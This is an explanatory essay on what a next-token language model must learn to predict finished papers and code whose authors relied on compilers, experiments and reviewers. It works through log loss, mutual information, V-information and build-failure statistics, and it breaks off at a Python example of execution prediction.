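# Predicting finished text whose authors consulted compilers, experiments and reviewers

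## The question: what it takes to predict text that the world helped to write

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the network is good at guessing what comes next in documents from the internet, books and code repositories. Researchers call this next-token prediction. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word, part of a longer one or a few digits. The model uses the preceding text, called its context, to give a probability to each possible next token.

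Much of that material draws on more than its author's own thinking. A programmer runs the code, reads the error message and changes a line. A chemist weighs the product of a reaction. A referee raises objections and the author rewrites the discussion. Usually only the finished program, paper or report reaches the internet, without the drafts, failed runs and reviews behind it. A model that learns from finished text has to predict the consequences of error messages, measurements and reviews that are missing from its context, and people who have thought about this disagree on what it takes.

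### One token in a results section

In the methods section of an invented chemistry paper, the chemists name two compounds and a catalyst, and report that they heated the mixture to 80 degrees for twelve hours. The results section begins "The reaction gave the product in a yield of", and the next token is 73, meaning that the chemists recovered 73% of the product that was theoretically possible.

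During training, the network processes the context up to "yield of" once, in a forward pass, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training software looks up the probability given to the true token, 73, and computes a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred possible percentages gets a penalty of 6.6 bits. If it has learned that reactions of this kind mostly yield between 70 and 79%, and puts 8% on each of those ten numbers, the penalty is 3.6 bits. With the chemists' notebook in its context, it could put nearly all the probability on 73, and the penalty would be close to zero. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the network's numbers slightly, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.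 The same happens at every other token of the document, always with the real text as context rather than the model's own guesses.

The forward pass does the same amount of computation for the 73 as for a comma, though the 73 may have taken the authors a month of work and the comma took none. The penalty also counts both tokens equally, so a model can reach a good average over the whole paper while doing poorly on the few tokens that report what happened.

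### Why the author's ability is not a ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, argues against the common inference that because people wrote the text, a model that learns to predict it has no reason to become more capable than people. Some people do hold this view, as one commenter on the post had heard skilled Google engineers say that even huge networks must level off at human intelligence because the internet is at human level.

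Yudkowsky's counterexamples are texts that are easier to produce than to predict. In one, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and types 8633, 89, 97. A model whose context ends at 8633 has to factor that number before it can put much probability on 89. If the primes have several hundred digits, the writer can still multiply them in an instant, but the model has to solve the factoring problem whose difficulty keeps RSA encryption secure. Pairs of a hash and its source text work the same way. A hash function quickly turns any text into a short string of fixed length, but there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. Someone who prints the hash before the text therefore sets a puzzle that they could not solve themselves. Yudkowsky did not expect the GPT models to solve such puzzles at any serious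 size. He used them only to show that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than the author.

He then moved to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports what happened that day, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example in which a doctor notes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. The doctor only had to record this, but a model that has read only as far as "cough" has to work out how the illness will develop or rely on how often coughs and fevers appear together in text.

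Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the argument in 2025, on the website for their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?" uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind its motion. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would get a lower loss if some part of it could work out when Mars would appear to turn and travel backwards across the sky, even though Brahe could not work this out himself.

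These cases all refute the ceiling, but they differ in how far the available text determines the answer. The number 8633 fully determines its factors, and enough computation will find them. Brahe's earlier entries, together with the right law, nearly determine the next one. The methods section of the chemistry paper may determine little about the yield, which also depends on things nobody wrote down, such as damp in the solvent or an impurity in the catalyst. Extra intelligence helps a predictor only to the extent that the context and what the model has already learned determine the answer.

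So the argument establishes only that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, because a model that already predicts as well as a person can still lower its loss by predicting better. In the later discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader paraphrased the claim in roughly these terms and added that it holds for practically every task, including chess and calculating pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he had meant.

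### What a bounded model learns

Yudkowsky went further in the post, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and concluding that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the narrow claim in a reply but rejected this further step. He argued that part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and that without a limit on resources this task is just as open-ended as predicting the internet. His example was a friend who had analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which requires a human brain with a predictive model of a vast number of particle collisions and of the detectors that record them. Scott Alexander (2026) draws the same parallel in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, saying that a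 person predicts the next piece of sense data at the same level of description at which an AI predicts the next token.

If both tasks have no upper limit, comparing their difficulty is not very informative, so Kulveit wanted to look instead at the limits of each system's architecture, data and computation. The best conceivable score on a loss is a poor guide to what a learner with limited resources will do. He observed that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that imagining a mind that could succeed teaches us almost nothing about them. Yudkowsky had stressed that a model must predict people's mistakes and not merely make its own. Kulveit divided those mistakes into systematic and random ones. A model may predict the systematic ones with the least computation by running through the same faulty steps, but a system with limited resources would waste effort trying to predict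 the random ones.

Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to rank the two tasks in their ideal forms. He was arguing against people who believed in a ceiling, and his claim was that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task. Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong but still objected to the reasoning. The two therefore agreed on the claim that matters for finished text. The post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* supports that claim with a direct comparison in which it reports that the models won. But the comparison covered tokens of every kind, and most tokens don't record an outcome, such as the result of an experiment or a compiler run.

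The sceptical commenters questioned a weaker part of the argument. Even if a nearly perfect predictor of the internet would need enormous powers, no one had shown that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would come anywhere near perfect. We therefore can't infer what a network could do at a plausible level of performance from what it could do at an implausible one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the clearest example in the same discussion. Suppose you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player with no special ability can still win a third of the time by ignoring the encrypted message and picking at random.

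Results sections could be like this game. A model might achieve a respectable loss on them by using the usual range of yields, the tendency of authors to publish what worked, and the phrasing of the previous sentence, without modelling the reaction itself. The loss favours any method that predicts well, whether or not it uses the underlying law of nature. A note to the Brahe example on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

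### The structure behind the data

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post from 2022, argues that the limit on a text-predicting model's abilities is set by everything that helped produce the text, rather than by the best author. For example, the internet holds many games between copies of the chess program Stockfish. A person typed or uploaded them, but a model would need to play chess at Stockfish's level to predict the moves really well. The post suggests that it is better to think of the whole universe as the author, with people as the part of it that touches the keyboard.

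Commenters on that post recognised the "simulator" thesis, which the pseudonymous writer janus had worked out at length the same year. Janus argues that the most a model can learn from a dataset is the conditional structure behind all the authors together, meaning what tends to follow from what and under which conditions, rather than the skill of the most capable author. Janus compares this to physics, where people inferred laws that nobody has observed directly from many particular cases, and those laws also cover cases that never occurred. A model that has inferred such rules from text can apply them to a situation that no document describes. Janus calls a model in this role a "simulator", since it carries a described situation forward one token at a time.

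This raises the limit a long way, but janus had two reservations. The structure may be hard to extract from the data, and the context of most training samples omits much of what determined the continuation, so many different states of the world fit the same opening words. For example, the chemistry paper's methods section is consistent with a yield of 73% and with one of 41%. If the difference came from a damp solvent that the section doesn't mention, no amount of skill with the conditional structure would let a predictor tell which yield occurred.

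The order of a text also affects how hard it is to predict. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi pointed out that documents often give the outcome before the events that led to it. A real chemistry paper has an abstract that probably contains the 73, so the model can copy the number when it reaches the results section. The difficult prediction then comes in the abstract, where the model has even less context. After the abstract, the model has to work backwards from a known result to the procedure that would give it.

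### Missing thought and missing answers

Finished text leaves out two things, which Yudkowsky's list of hard cases doesn't distinguish. One is the author's thinking. He notes that a person can spend an hour on the verses of a rap battle, while GPT-4 must predict each word in a couple of hundred serial steps, or however many layers the network has. More computation on the same context could in principle replace that thinking, and a model can do some of it in writing. Christiano contrasted a model that predicts the outcome of a news story directly with one that predicts a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. He expected each to do better in some respects, since the model has absorbed much unspoken knowledge about news stories but can also borrow useful steps from human reasoning.

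The other omission is outside feedback, which is information that an author got by running, measuring or asking rather than by thinking. With only paper and unlimited time, the rapper would write better verses, but the chemist would only produce a better-argued guess at the yield and would still have to run the reaction to measure it.

Authors get outside feedback from three main sources, which differ in how much of the feedback someone in the locked room could work out. Compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run, report errors in the code, and tests show whether it behaves as intended. This feedback is computable, meaning that a patient enough programmer could work it out by hand from the program and its inputs. Laboratory experiments give measured feedback, which depends on the state of the physical world. Reviewers give judgments, which depend partly on the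 manuscript and partly on who happened to read it.

In 2024 a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the case of a model that only predicts human text academic, because developers had added other kinds of training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies were reportedly using more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a grade, than for pre-training. Some of those grades come from running the model's code, which gives the model outside feedback of its own. The reviewer still thought the simpler case was worth practising on before the harder ones. Sutskever described pre-training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", which fits that case well.

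A model that puts a high probability on the 73 might be capable of superhuman inference, which means predicting the outcome from the context better than the best-informed people could before they had the feedback. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* thought that predicting results sections requires this, since people who could predict the results would not have needed to run the experiment. This argument fits results that surprised the researchers, but it doesn't fit many other papers, because chemists often run reactions that they expect to work.

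Or the model might contain a world model, which predicts what an environment will return after an action without performing the action. It could then run a rough version of the reaction or the program internally. This differs from superhuman inference, which is about how well the model predicts rather than how it does so. A crude simulation can do worse than an experienced chemist, and a model that has learned from thousands of similar papers could beat the chemist without simulating anything.

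The modest possibility is that a model only makes calibrated guesses. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that claims it gives 70% turn out true 70% of the time. Log loss rewards this directly. If seven in ten reactions of some type succeed, a model that always gives success a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the word "succeeded" or "failed", while one that always gives 99% has an average loss of 2.0 bits. A model can get the lower loss without being able to tell which reactions will succeed. One way to test whether it can do more is to change a detail in the methods section, such as lowering the temperature from 80 degrees to 20, and compare the shift in the model's probabilities with what happens in a real flask.

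## How many bits the missing feedback is worth

Log loss can be measured in bits, so we can also measure in bits how much a compiler, experiment or reviewer contributed to a finished text. This contribution is the amount by which a predictor's average loss would fall if we added the missing feedback to its context. Information theory gives a way to calculate that amount. A better predictor could recover some of it without the feedback, but no predictor could recover the rest without seeing the feedback.

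### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a result is before it is known. It is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all possible results, where p is each result's probability. Since log2(1/p) is the log loss on a result to which a predictor gave probability p, entropy is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the correct probabilities. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain result has 0 bits, and a test that a program passes with probability 0.6 has 0.97 bits.

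Let X stand for the finished text, C for the context and F for the outside feedback. The conditional entropy H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the text for someone who has the context. Someone who also has the feedback is left with H(X|C,F). The difference between these is the mutual information I(X;F|C), so

H(X|C) = I(X;F|C) + H(X|C,F).

The left-hand side is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach from the context alone. On the right, I(X;F|C) counts the bits the feedback would have supplied, such as the 73 in the invented chemistry paper. H(X|C,F) counts the bits that stay unpredictable even if the predictor has the chemists' notebook, such as whether the chemists write that the reaction "gave" or "afforded" the product.

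Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;F|C) also equals H(F|C) − H(F|C,X), the drop in uncertainty about the feedback from reading the text. The subtracted entropy can't be negative, so the feedback contributes at most H(F|C) bits to the whole document, which is the uncertainty about the feedback before reading it. A failed test might lead an author to change the title, the abstract and forty pages of discussion, but leaving the pass-or-fail verdict out of the context raises the best achievable loss on all of that by at most 1 bit in total. Once a few words have revealed the verdict, an ideal predictor can anticipate its other effects.

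Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained a language model on a case where the missing bits are easy to count. They took random strings of 32 bits and applied a fixed rule four times. The rule sets each bit's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours, so the starting string fully determines the result. When they hid h of the starting bits from the model, its loss on the result settled at h bits, one for each hidden bit. But the computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, as expected if the model tries all 2^h possible starting strings and discards those that contradict the part of the result it has already seen.

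Unreliable feedback gives less information about the work than its own entropy. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating language models, gives the example of a program that is correct with probability 0.4. Reliable tests settle whether it is correct, so their result is worth 0.97 bits. Suppose a language model writes a verdict instead, approving 10% of incorrect programs and rejecting 15% of correct ones. It approves 40% of programs overall, so its verdict is as hard to predict as the test result, but the verdict is worth only 0.45 bits about whether the program is correct.

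### Why the best prediction is often a spread

Suppose the possible results have true probabilities p, and a predictor states probabilities r instead. Its average loss splits into two sums:

Σ p log2(1/r) = Σ p log2(1/p) + Σ p log2(p/r).

The first sum on the right is the entropy, which the predictor can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from stating the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals p for every result. A predictor therefore has the lowest expected loss when it states the true probabilities given its context. *On Experiments* (2025) shows that, under log loss, seeing an experiment's outcome reduces the loss on average by exactly the mutual information between that outcome and the unknown quantity.

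If the context leaves ten yields equally likely, for example, a model that puts 10% on each has a loss of 3.3 bits, while one that puts 91% on a single yield and 1% on each of the others has an average loss of 6.0 bits. In such cases, training on finished text pushes a model to spread its probability over the yields that such a methods section leads to, rather than favour one of them. If a model still puts 90% on the right number in paper after paper, the information must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from copies of the papers in its training data. A model that writes a paper, rather than predicting one, has to give a single number from the range, and so invents a result.

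*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to use log loss beyond its convenience for training networks. It requires that the measured benefit of extra information not go up when we replace the predicted quantity with a simpler version that keeps everything the extra information bears on. For quantities with three or more possible values, only mutual information, the benefit measured by log loss, meets this condition, apart from the choice of unit. Other measures also meet it for yes-or-no quantities. When both predictors share a context, the mutual information becomes I(X;F|C).

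Bits don't track importance, however. Whether a drug works and whether a paper uses British spelling are each worth at most one bit.

### Checks that filter drafts

A programmer might write a draft, run a check, and start afresh whenever the draft fails, publishing the first one that passes. If a fraction q of drafts pass, each passing program is 1/q times as common among published programs as among drafts, because the failures have been removed. A predictor that models the drafts but ignores the check gives each published program q times the probability it should have, so its loss on each one is log2(1/q) bits too high.

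If a check passes 60% of drafts (q = 0.6, chosen only for illustration), the extra loss is 0.74 bits. With ten independent checks at that rate, only about one draft in 165 passes them all, and the extra loss is 7.4 bits. In a thousand-token program that is 0.007 bits per token, which would hardly show in the average loss, even though it separates working programs from drafts, most of which fail.

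These bits are a KL divergence, not part of I(X;F|C). They come from wrong probabilities, so a better predictor can avoid them. The programmer's record of failed attempts wouldn't help such a predictor, because each draft is independent of the ones before it and the number of failures doesn't affect which program finally passes. The predictor needs to recognise which programs pass, and the published code a model is trained on consists mostly of programs that did. For a check such as compilation, recognising them takes only computation.

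Developers can also build such a filter into a model on purpose. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train a pre-trained model to approximate a version of itself with the incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. On a benchmark of theorems for the proof checker Lean, their method beat all earlier ones on coverage. This matters because the usual reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less diverse.

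### Error messages that guide a repair

Few programmers start afresh after every failure. They read the error message and change the line it points to, which can put many more bits into the finished program than redrawing would. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing uncertain text from scanned pages, includes a short proof that redrawing sets the minimum. Of all the distributions confined to a given set of strings, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, log2(1/q), where q is the set's probability under the original. Redrawing until a program passes gives this filtered distribution. Under any other procedure that always ends in a passing program, a predictor of first drafts needs at least as many extra bits on average.

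The extra loss can be much larger when the feedback supplies the correction. Suppose that 40% of drafts call a library function by its old name and fail, while one draft in a thousand uses the new name. If programmers discard failed drafts and write new ones until one works, the finished programs mostly avoid the function, and the extra loss is still 0.74 bits. But if the error message contains the new name and programmers type it in, about 40% of the finished programs contain a name that almost no draft contained. A predictor of first drafts then loses 8.6 extra bits on each of those programs, or 3.5 bits averaged over all programs. A predictor can avoid most of this loss by learning the new name from other programs written for the new version of the library.

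Under the entropy limit, a pass or fail verdict is worth at most 1 bit, while a message that names one of 200 lines can be worth up to 7.6. *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026), a paper on data structures, includes a bound that covers both kinds of feedback together. If M possibilities are equally likely, someone who learns that an event of probability ρ has happened and receives a message with at most 2^λ possible values still has at least log2 M − λ − log2(1/ρ) bits of uncertainty. For example, a million equally likely programs carry about 20 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the program passed a check that 60% of them pass, and receiving a message that names one of 200 lines, would leave at least 11.6 bits.

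A similar limit applies to the person who makes the repair. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a controller that observes a system before acting can remove more uncertainty about the system's final state than the best controller that acts blind, but the improvement is at most the mutual information gained by observing. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* describes this as at most one bit of improvement for each bit of information. An error message that narrows sixteen equally likely faults to four supplies 2 bits, so it can give the programmer at most 2 bits of extra certainty. This limit holds for a single step. Debugging usually takes several rounds, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that adding up the information from each round doesn't give a valid limit for every strategy.

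Experiments with language models show how much the content of feedback matters. *Seq@K* (2026) tests models that get feedback between attempts at a task. On a benchmark graded against a list of criteria, models told only that their attempt had failed went on to meet about as many of the criteria they had missed as models that tried again independently. Critiques from a critic that couldn't see the criteria did no better, but critiques from one that could helped models meet many more. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that runtime errors and sample solutions were each informative in training on code, and that they complemented each other.

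### A yield reported to one decimal place

A measured value needs a slightly different calculation, because it has many possible values and two runs of the same reaction rarely agree exactly. Suppose the chemists report their yield to 0.1 of a percentage point, and a predictor's forecast is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ points. If the forecast is well calibrated, its expected loss is close to

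log2(σ/0.1) + ½ log2(2πe),

where the second term is about 2.05 bits. Suppose also that repeated runs of the same reaction vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| What the predictor has | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yields for this kind of reaction | 10 points | 8.7 bits |
| A better forecast for this reaction | 5 points | 7.7 bits |
| Typical yields and one earlier run of the same reaction | 2.8 points | 6.9 bits |
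| A perfect theory, with only the variation between runs left | 2 points | 6.4 bits |
| The notebook entry for the reported run | none | 0 bits |

The measurement is worth 8.7 bits to a predictor that knows only typical yields. Perfect theory could save 2.3 of them, because it would give the exact average yield under the stated conditions but not the outcome of one run. The other 6.4 bits depend on details that the methods section leaves out, such as damp in the solvent. Superhuman inference about chemistry could therefore gain at most 2.3 bits on this number, or 1.3 if the best human forecasts already have a standard deviation of 5 points. A single earlier run in the context saves 1.8 bits, most of what perfect theory could save.

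If the yield were reported as a whole percentage, every forecast in the table would need 3.3 fewer bits, but the gap between typical knowledge and perfect theory would still be 2.3 bits. About half of the 6.4 bits that remain even with perfect theory therefore come from the digit after the decimal point. The figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume a Gaussian distribution. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* notes that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, and real yields can't go above 100%.

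The losses also depend on whether the stated standard deviation matches the predictor's actual errors. If a predictor states 2 points when its errors are really about 10, its expected loss rises from 8.7 to 23.7 bits. Stating 10 when the errors are about 2 adds only 1.6 bits. Log loss therefore penalizes a model much more for predicting as if it had a perfect theory than for lacking one. The right standard deviation depends on how often real experiments surprise chemists, which researchers have measured.

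### When computation can replace the feedback

Computable feedback, however, has zero entropy for a reasoner that has unlimited computation and knows the program. If a tutorial prints a program and then its output, that reasoner predicts the output with zero loss. It remains uncertain about the errors in a draft it can't see, but it can check every candidate for the finished program and rule out the ones that fail, so it never incurs the extra log2(1/q) bits of loss.

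Real predictors have to stop computing at some point. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapted Shannon's quantities to this situation. They start from a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction methods a reasoner can use, such as all networks of a certain size. The V-entropy H_V(X|C) is the lowest average log loss that methods in V can reach, or approach as closely as we like, when they predict X from C. V-information is the drop in this entropy that the context brings:

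I_V(C→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|C).

The family V must allow the reasoner to ignore the context, so that extra information never makes the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible method, these definitions reduce to Shannon's. Restricting V never lowers the entropy.

The value of missing feedback to a limited predictor is H_V(X|C) − H_V(X|C,F), the same kind of difference with the context in both terms. It can be large even when I(X;F|C) is zero. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone who has the encrypted text can recover the plain text, so by Shannon's measure both contain the same information about the sender's plans. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted text, and decrypting it creates usable information. Running a compiler is similar. The source code already determines the compiler's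 message, but having the message saves the predictor work that it may be unable to do.

How much a message helps therefore depends on the model that reads it. In the coding tests of *Seq@K*, models had up to five attempts and after a failure were told only that their code had failed, a one-bit verdict. Compared with five independent attempts, this feedback changed the success rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 percentage points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 17 to 26 points. *Seq@K* attributes this to Sonnet's ability to work out why its code failed. Sonnet could supply much of the missing error message by reasoning about code it already had.

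V-information measures how well the best available method predicts, but not how much information that method has to contain. Finzi and colleagues measure both. For a dataset X and a time limit T, they consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps, and choose the program P* with the smallest sum of length in bits and expected log loss on the data. The expected loss of P*, E[log2(1/P*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X). The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T(X), which represents the amount of structure that a reasoner with this much time can extract.

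Pseudorandom generators produce output whose entropy is much higher for a reasoner with limited computation than by Shannon's measure. A generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses. The output has only k bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues proved that the entropy is almost n bits for a reasoner limited to polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. They also proved that the epiplexity stays close to a constant, so this reasoner finds essentially nothing to learn in the output.

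Other deterministic results are easier to predict. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule, given the starting state. In every case, the context completely determined the answer. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. With rule 30, the one from the hidden-bit experiment, they made no progress, and the result remained as unpredictable as noise. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models got more computation. Whether a limited predictor can anticipate computable feedback therefore depends on the particular computation and on how much of it the predictor can do.

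A further experiment with rule 54 compared a network that predicted the final state directly with one that wrote out the intermediate states first. With little computation, the direct network did better, probably because it had learned to recognise the moving patterns the rule produces and to predict what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, probably by learning the simple rule itself and applying it repeatedly. A model can therefore improve its predictions for some time without faithfully simulating the underlying process.

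The order of a text also affects a limited predictor, although Shannon's total is the same in any order. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict but led the models to extract more structure. After further training, these models were also better at judging which side had the advantage. A chemistry paper that gives its yield in the abstract, before the procedure, resembles the board-first games.

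Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a network's training curve, roughly as the area between the loss during training and the final loss. Epiplexity made up only a tiny fraction of the total information in web text, chess games and small images. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing estimates take too much compute to be used as a signal for steering a network directly during training.

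### Probabilities for results that nobody has computed

People often have reasonable expectations about what a program will do before they run it. Ordinary probability theory can't represent these expectations, because it requires any consequence of a statement to be at least as probable as the statement. The 87,653rd digit of π follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

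*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of doubt logical uncertainty and contrasts it with empirical uncertainty. You might know exactly which program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see or because you haven't had time to work out the digit of π that the program uses. You can work out the digit by thinking, as with computable feedback, but you have to look to learn how the coin landed, as with measured feedback.

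"Logical Induction" treats every mathematical statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability as the price of that share. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a polynomial-time algorithm can generate makes unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition, but it is far too slow for practical use and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

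A reasoner that meets the condition would make calibrated guesses about code that nobody has run. If there is no efficient way to predict very late digits of π, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to such a digit being a 7, until it has time to calculate the digit. If a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner learns to give those three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1 well before the program finishes, even when there is no general proof. If an error in one program always means that another returns 0, it learns that as well.

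Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run if the frequency of true claims converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of claims where it doesn't. The first claim stands alone, the next ten all depend on a single late digit of π, the next hundred on another, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for each claim, but a billion in a row may turn out true, and the reasoner will then look badly calibrated. A predictor of chemistry papers could have the same trouble if hundreds of the papers relied on one contaminated batch of catalyst.

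Calibration alone is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80% claims come true too rarely can raise the average by also giving 80% to claims it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger property that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in their reasoner's probabilities, again provided that the frequencies settle down. When they don't, the guarantee still holds if the reasoner learns how its earlier predictions turned out before it makes the next one. Next-token training meets this condition, since the real token follows every guess.

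## Compilers and tests: feedback that follows from the code

Compiler errors and test results are computable feedback, so a language model that knew the code, its inputs and the installed libraries could in principle work them out without being shown them. How hard this is depends on what programmers learn from their tools and how much computation each result requires.

### How often builds fail

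A build compiles a project's source files and links them with the libraries they use. *Programmers' Build Errors* (Seo, Sadowski and colleagues, 2014) analysed 26.6 million builds that 18,000 developers at Google ran over nine months. The developers ran an average of 10.1 builds a day in C++ and 6.98 in Java, and 37.4% of the C++ builds and 29.7% of the Java builds failed. The most common errors were dependency errors, in which the code refers to something the compiler can't find, such as a function from a library the programmer forgot to include.

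At these failure rates, a pass-or-fail result has an entropy of 0.95 bits in C++ and 0.88 bits in Java. For someone who knows only the average failure rate, a C++ developer's results therefore provide at most about ten bits of information a day, not counting the content of the error messages.

*Analyzing and Repairing Compilation Errors* (Mesbah, Rice and colleagues, 2019) reports that 26% of Java builds at Google failed when developers started them from a command line, but only 3% failed when they used an integrated development environment (IDE), which checks code as they type. The IDE users may have made many of the same mistakes and corrected them before starting a build, so a low failure rate in the logs doesn't show that programmers needed less feedback.

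Rabbani, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting “Programmers’ Build Errors” in the Visual Studio Context*, repeated the Google analysis on 13,300 builds from Microsoft's IDE, Visual Studio. Only 13.2% failed, and the median repair took 2.7 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for C++ and 12 for Java in the 2014 study. They suggest that Visual Studio may catch more errors early and that the projects were probably simpler than Google's very large ones. Users also differed greatly, and one failed 22 times in eight hours to build the same program.

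A C++ developer at Google had about 3.8 failed builds a day, which at 5 minutes each comes to 19 minutes of repair. The same calculation for Java gives 25 minutes, so repairing builds would take roughly 4 to 5% of an eight-hour day. The true share could be lower, because one repair often ends a run of several failed builds, or higher, because the estimate uses a median, which doesn't reflect the few repairs that take hours. Mesbah and colleagues attribute 47% of the time that Google's developers spent on broken Java builds to unresolved symbols, which are names that the compiler can't match to a definition.

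All of this concerns whether code compiles, a much weaker condition than doing what its author intended. Build logs don't show the time programmers spend on a program that compiles but gives the wrong answer.

### What the finished code keeps

Version histories preserve some drafts that a published program leaves out, but programmers often save a version only once it works. Published projects also contain a few deliberate records of what their authors found out. A test gives an input and the expected result, which the author may have copied from a run. A comment such as "version 2.3 returns nothing for an empty list" explains an odd-looking workaround and records what somebody learned by running the code. Many projects also include scripts that install and build them on a server. *CWM* (2025), a report from Meta on a language model for code, notes that these scripts are more reliable than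 instructions for human readers, because a mistake in a script makes the next automatic build fail.

Corrections can also end up far from the code that made them necessary. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, point out that programmers don't write a file from top to bottom. They sketch a function, find that it needs a library, and go back to add an import line at the top. A next-token predictor has to predict that import line before the function that needs it appears in the context. The import then makes the function easier to predict.

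This reversed order may help explain a common error in code that language models write. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), missing imports account for 56.6% of the compilation errors in the models' C++ programs and 35.5% of those in C. Like Google's developers, the models often refer to things that the compiler can't find. A programmer can go back and add a missing import, but a model that writes the file once from start to finish has to predict the imports before it writes the code that uses them.

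### How much public code works

Training data reflects the filtering done by compilers and tests only if the published code passed them. Much public code does not build reliably. Rabbani and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14 open-source Java systems in which 14% to 69% of automatic builds failed, depending on the system. Those builds include intermediate versions that somebody repaired later, so the share of broken code in the final versions could be lower.

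Meta's researchers ran into the problem when they wanted to record what public Python code does as it runs. They had to recreate a working set-up for each project, including the right versions of its libraries. For some projects they used a language-model agent that read the documentation, installed what was missing and tried to get the tests to pass. For others they adapted the project's own build scripts. The two methods produced more than 35,000 working set-ups. When the researchers tried older versions of the same projects, some failed because the set-up contained the libraries that the newest version needed.

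An unchanged file that ran on its author's computer may not run elsewhere. The feedback can be computed from the code and the environment it runs in, but a predictor's context often contains only the code. The predictor then has to infer the library version from the import lines, the date of the project or the way the author calls the library.

Even code that builds every day can contain a compilation error. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified fault from BusyBox, a collection of Unix utilities that users configure by switching options on and off. One passage defines a data structure only if options M1 and M2 are both on, but another uses it whenever M2 is on. The code therefore fails to compile only when M2 is on and M1 is off. Programmers who never build that combination get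 no error message, and the fault stays in the published code.

Finished code has therefore usually passed some checks in some set-up, but it may still contain bugs. A model that learns from it can pick up both the constructions that tend to pass such checks and the bugs that nobody's tools revealed.

### Working out what a program returns

Researchers test whether a model can supply the missing feedback itself by giving it a program and an input and asking for the output. They call this task execution prediction. A short Python function shows what it involves:

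```
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > total:
            total = total + x
    return total
```

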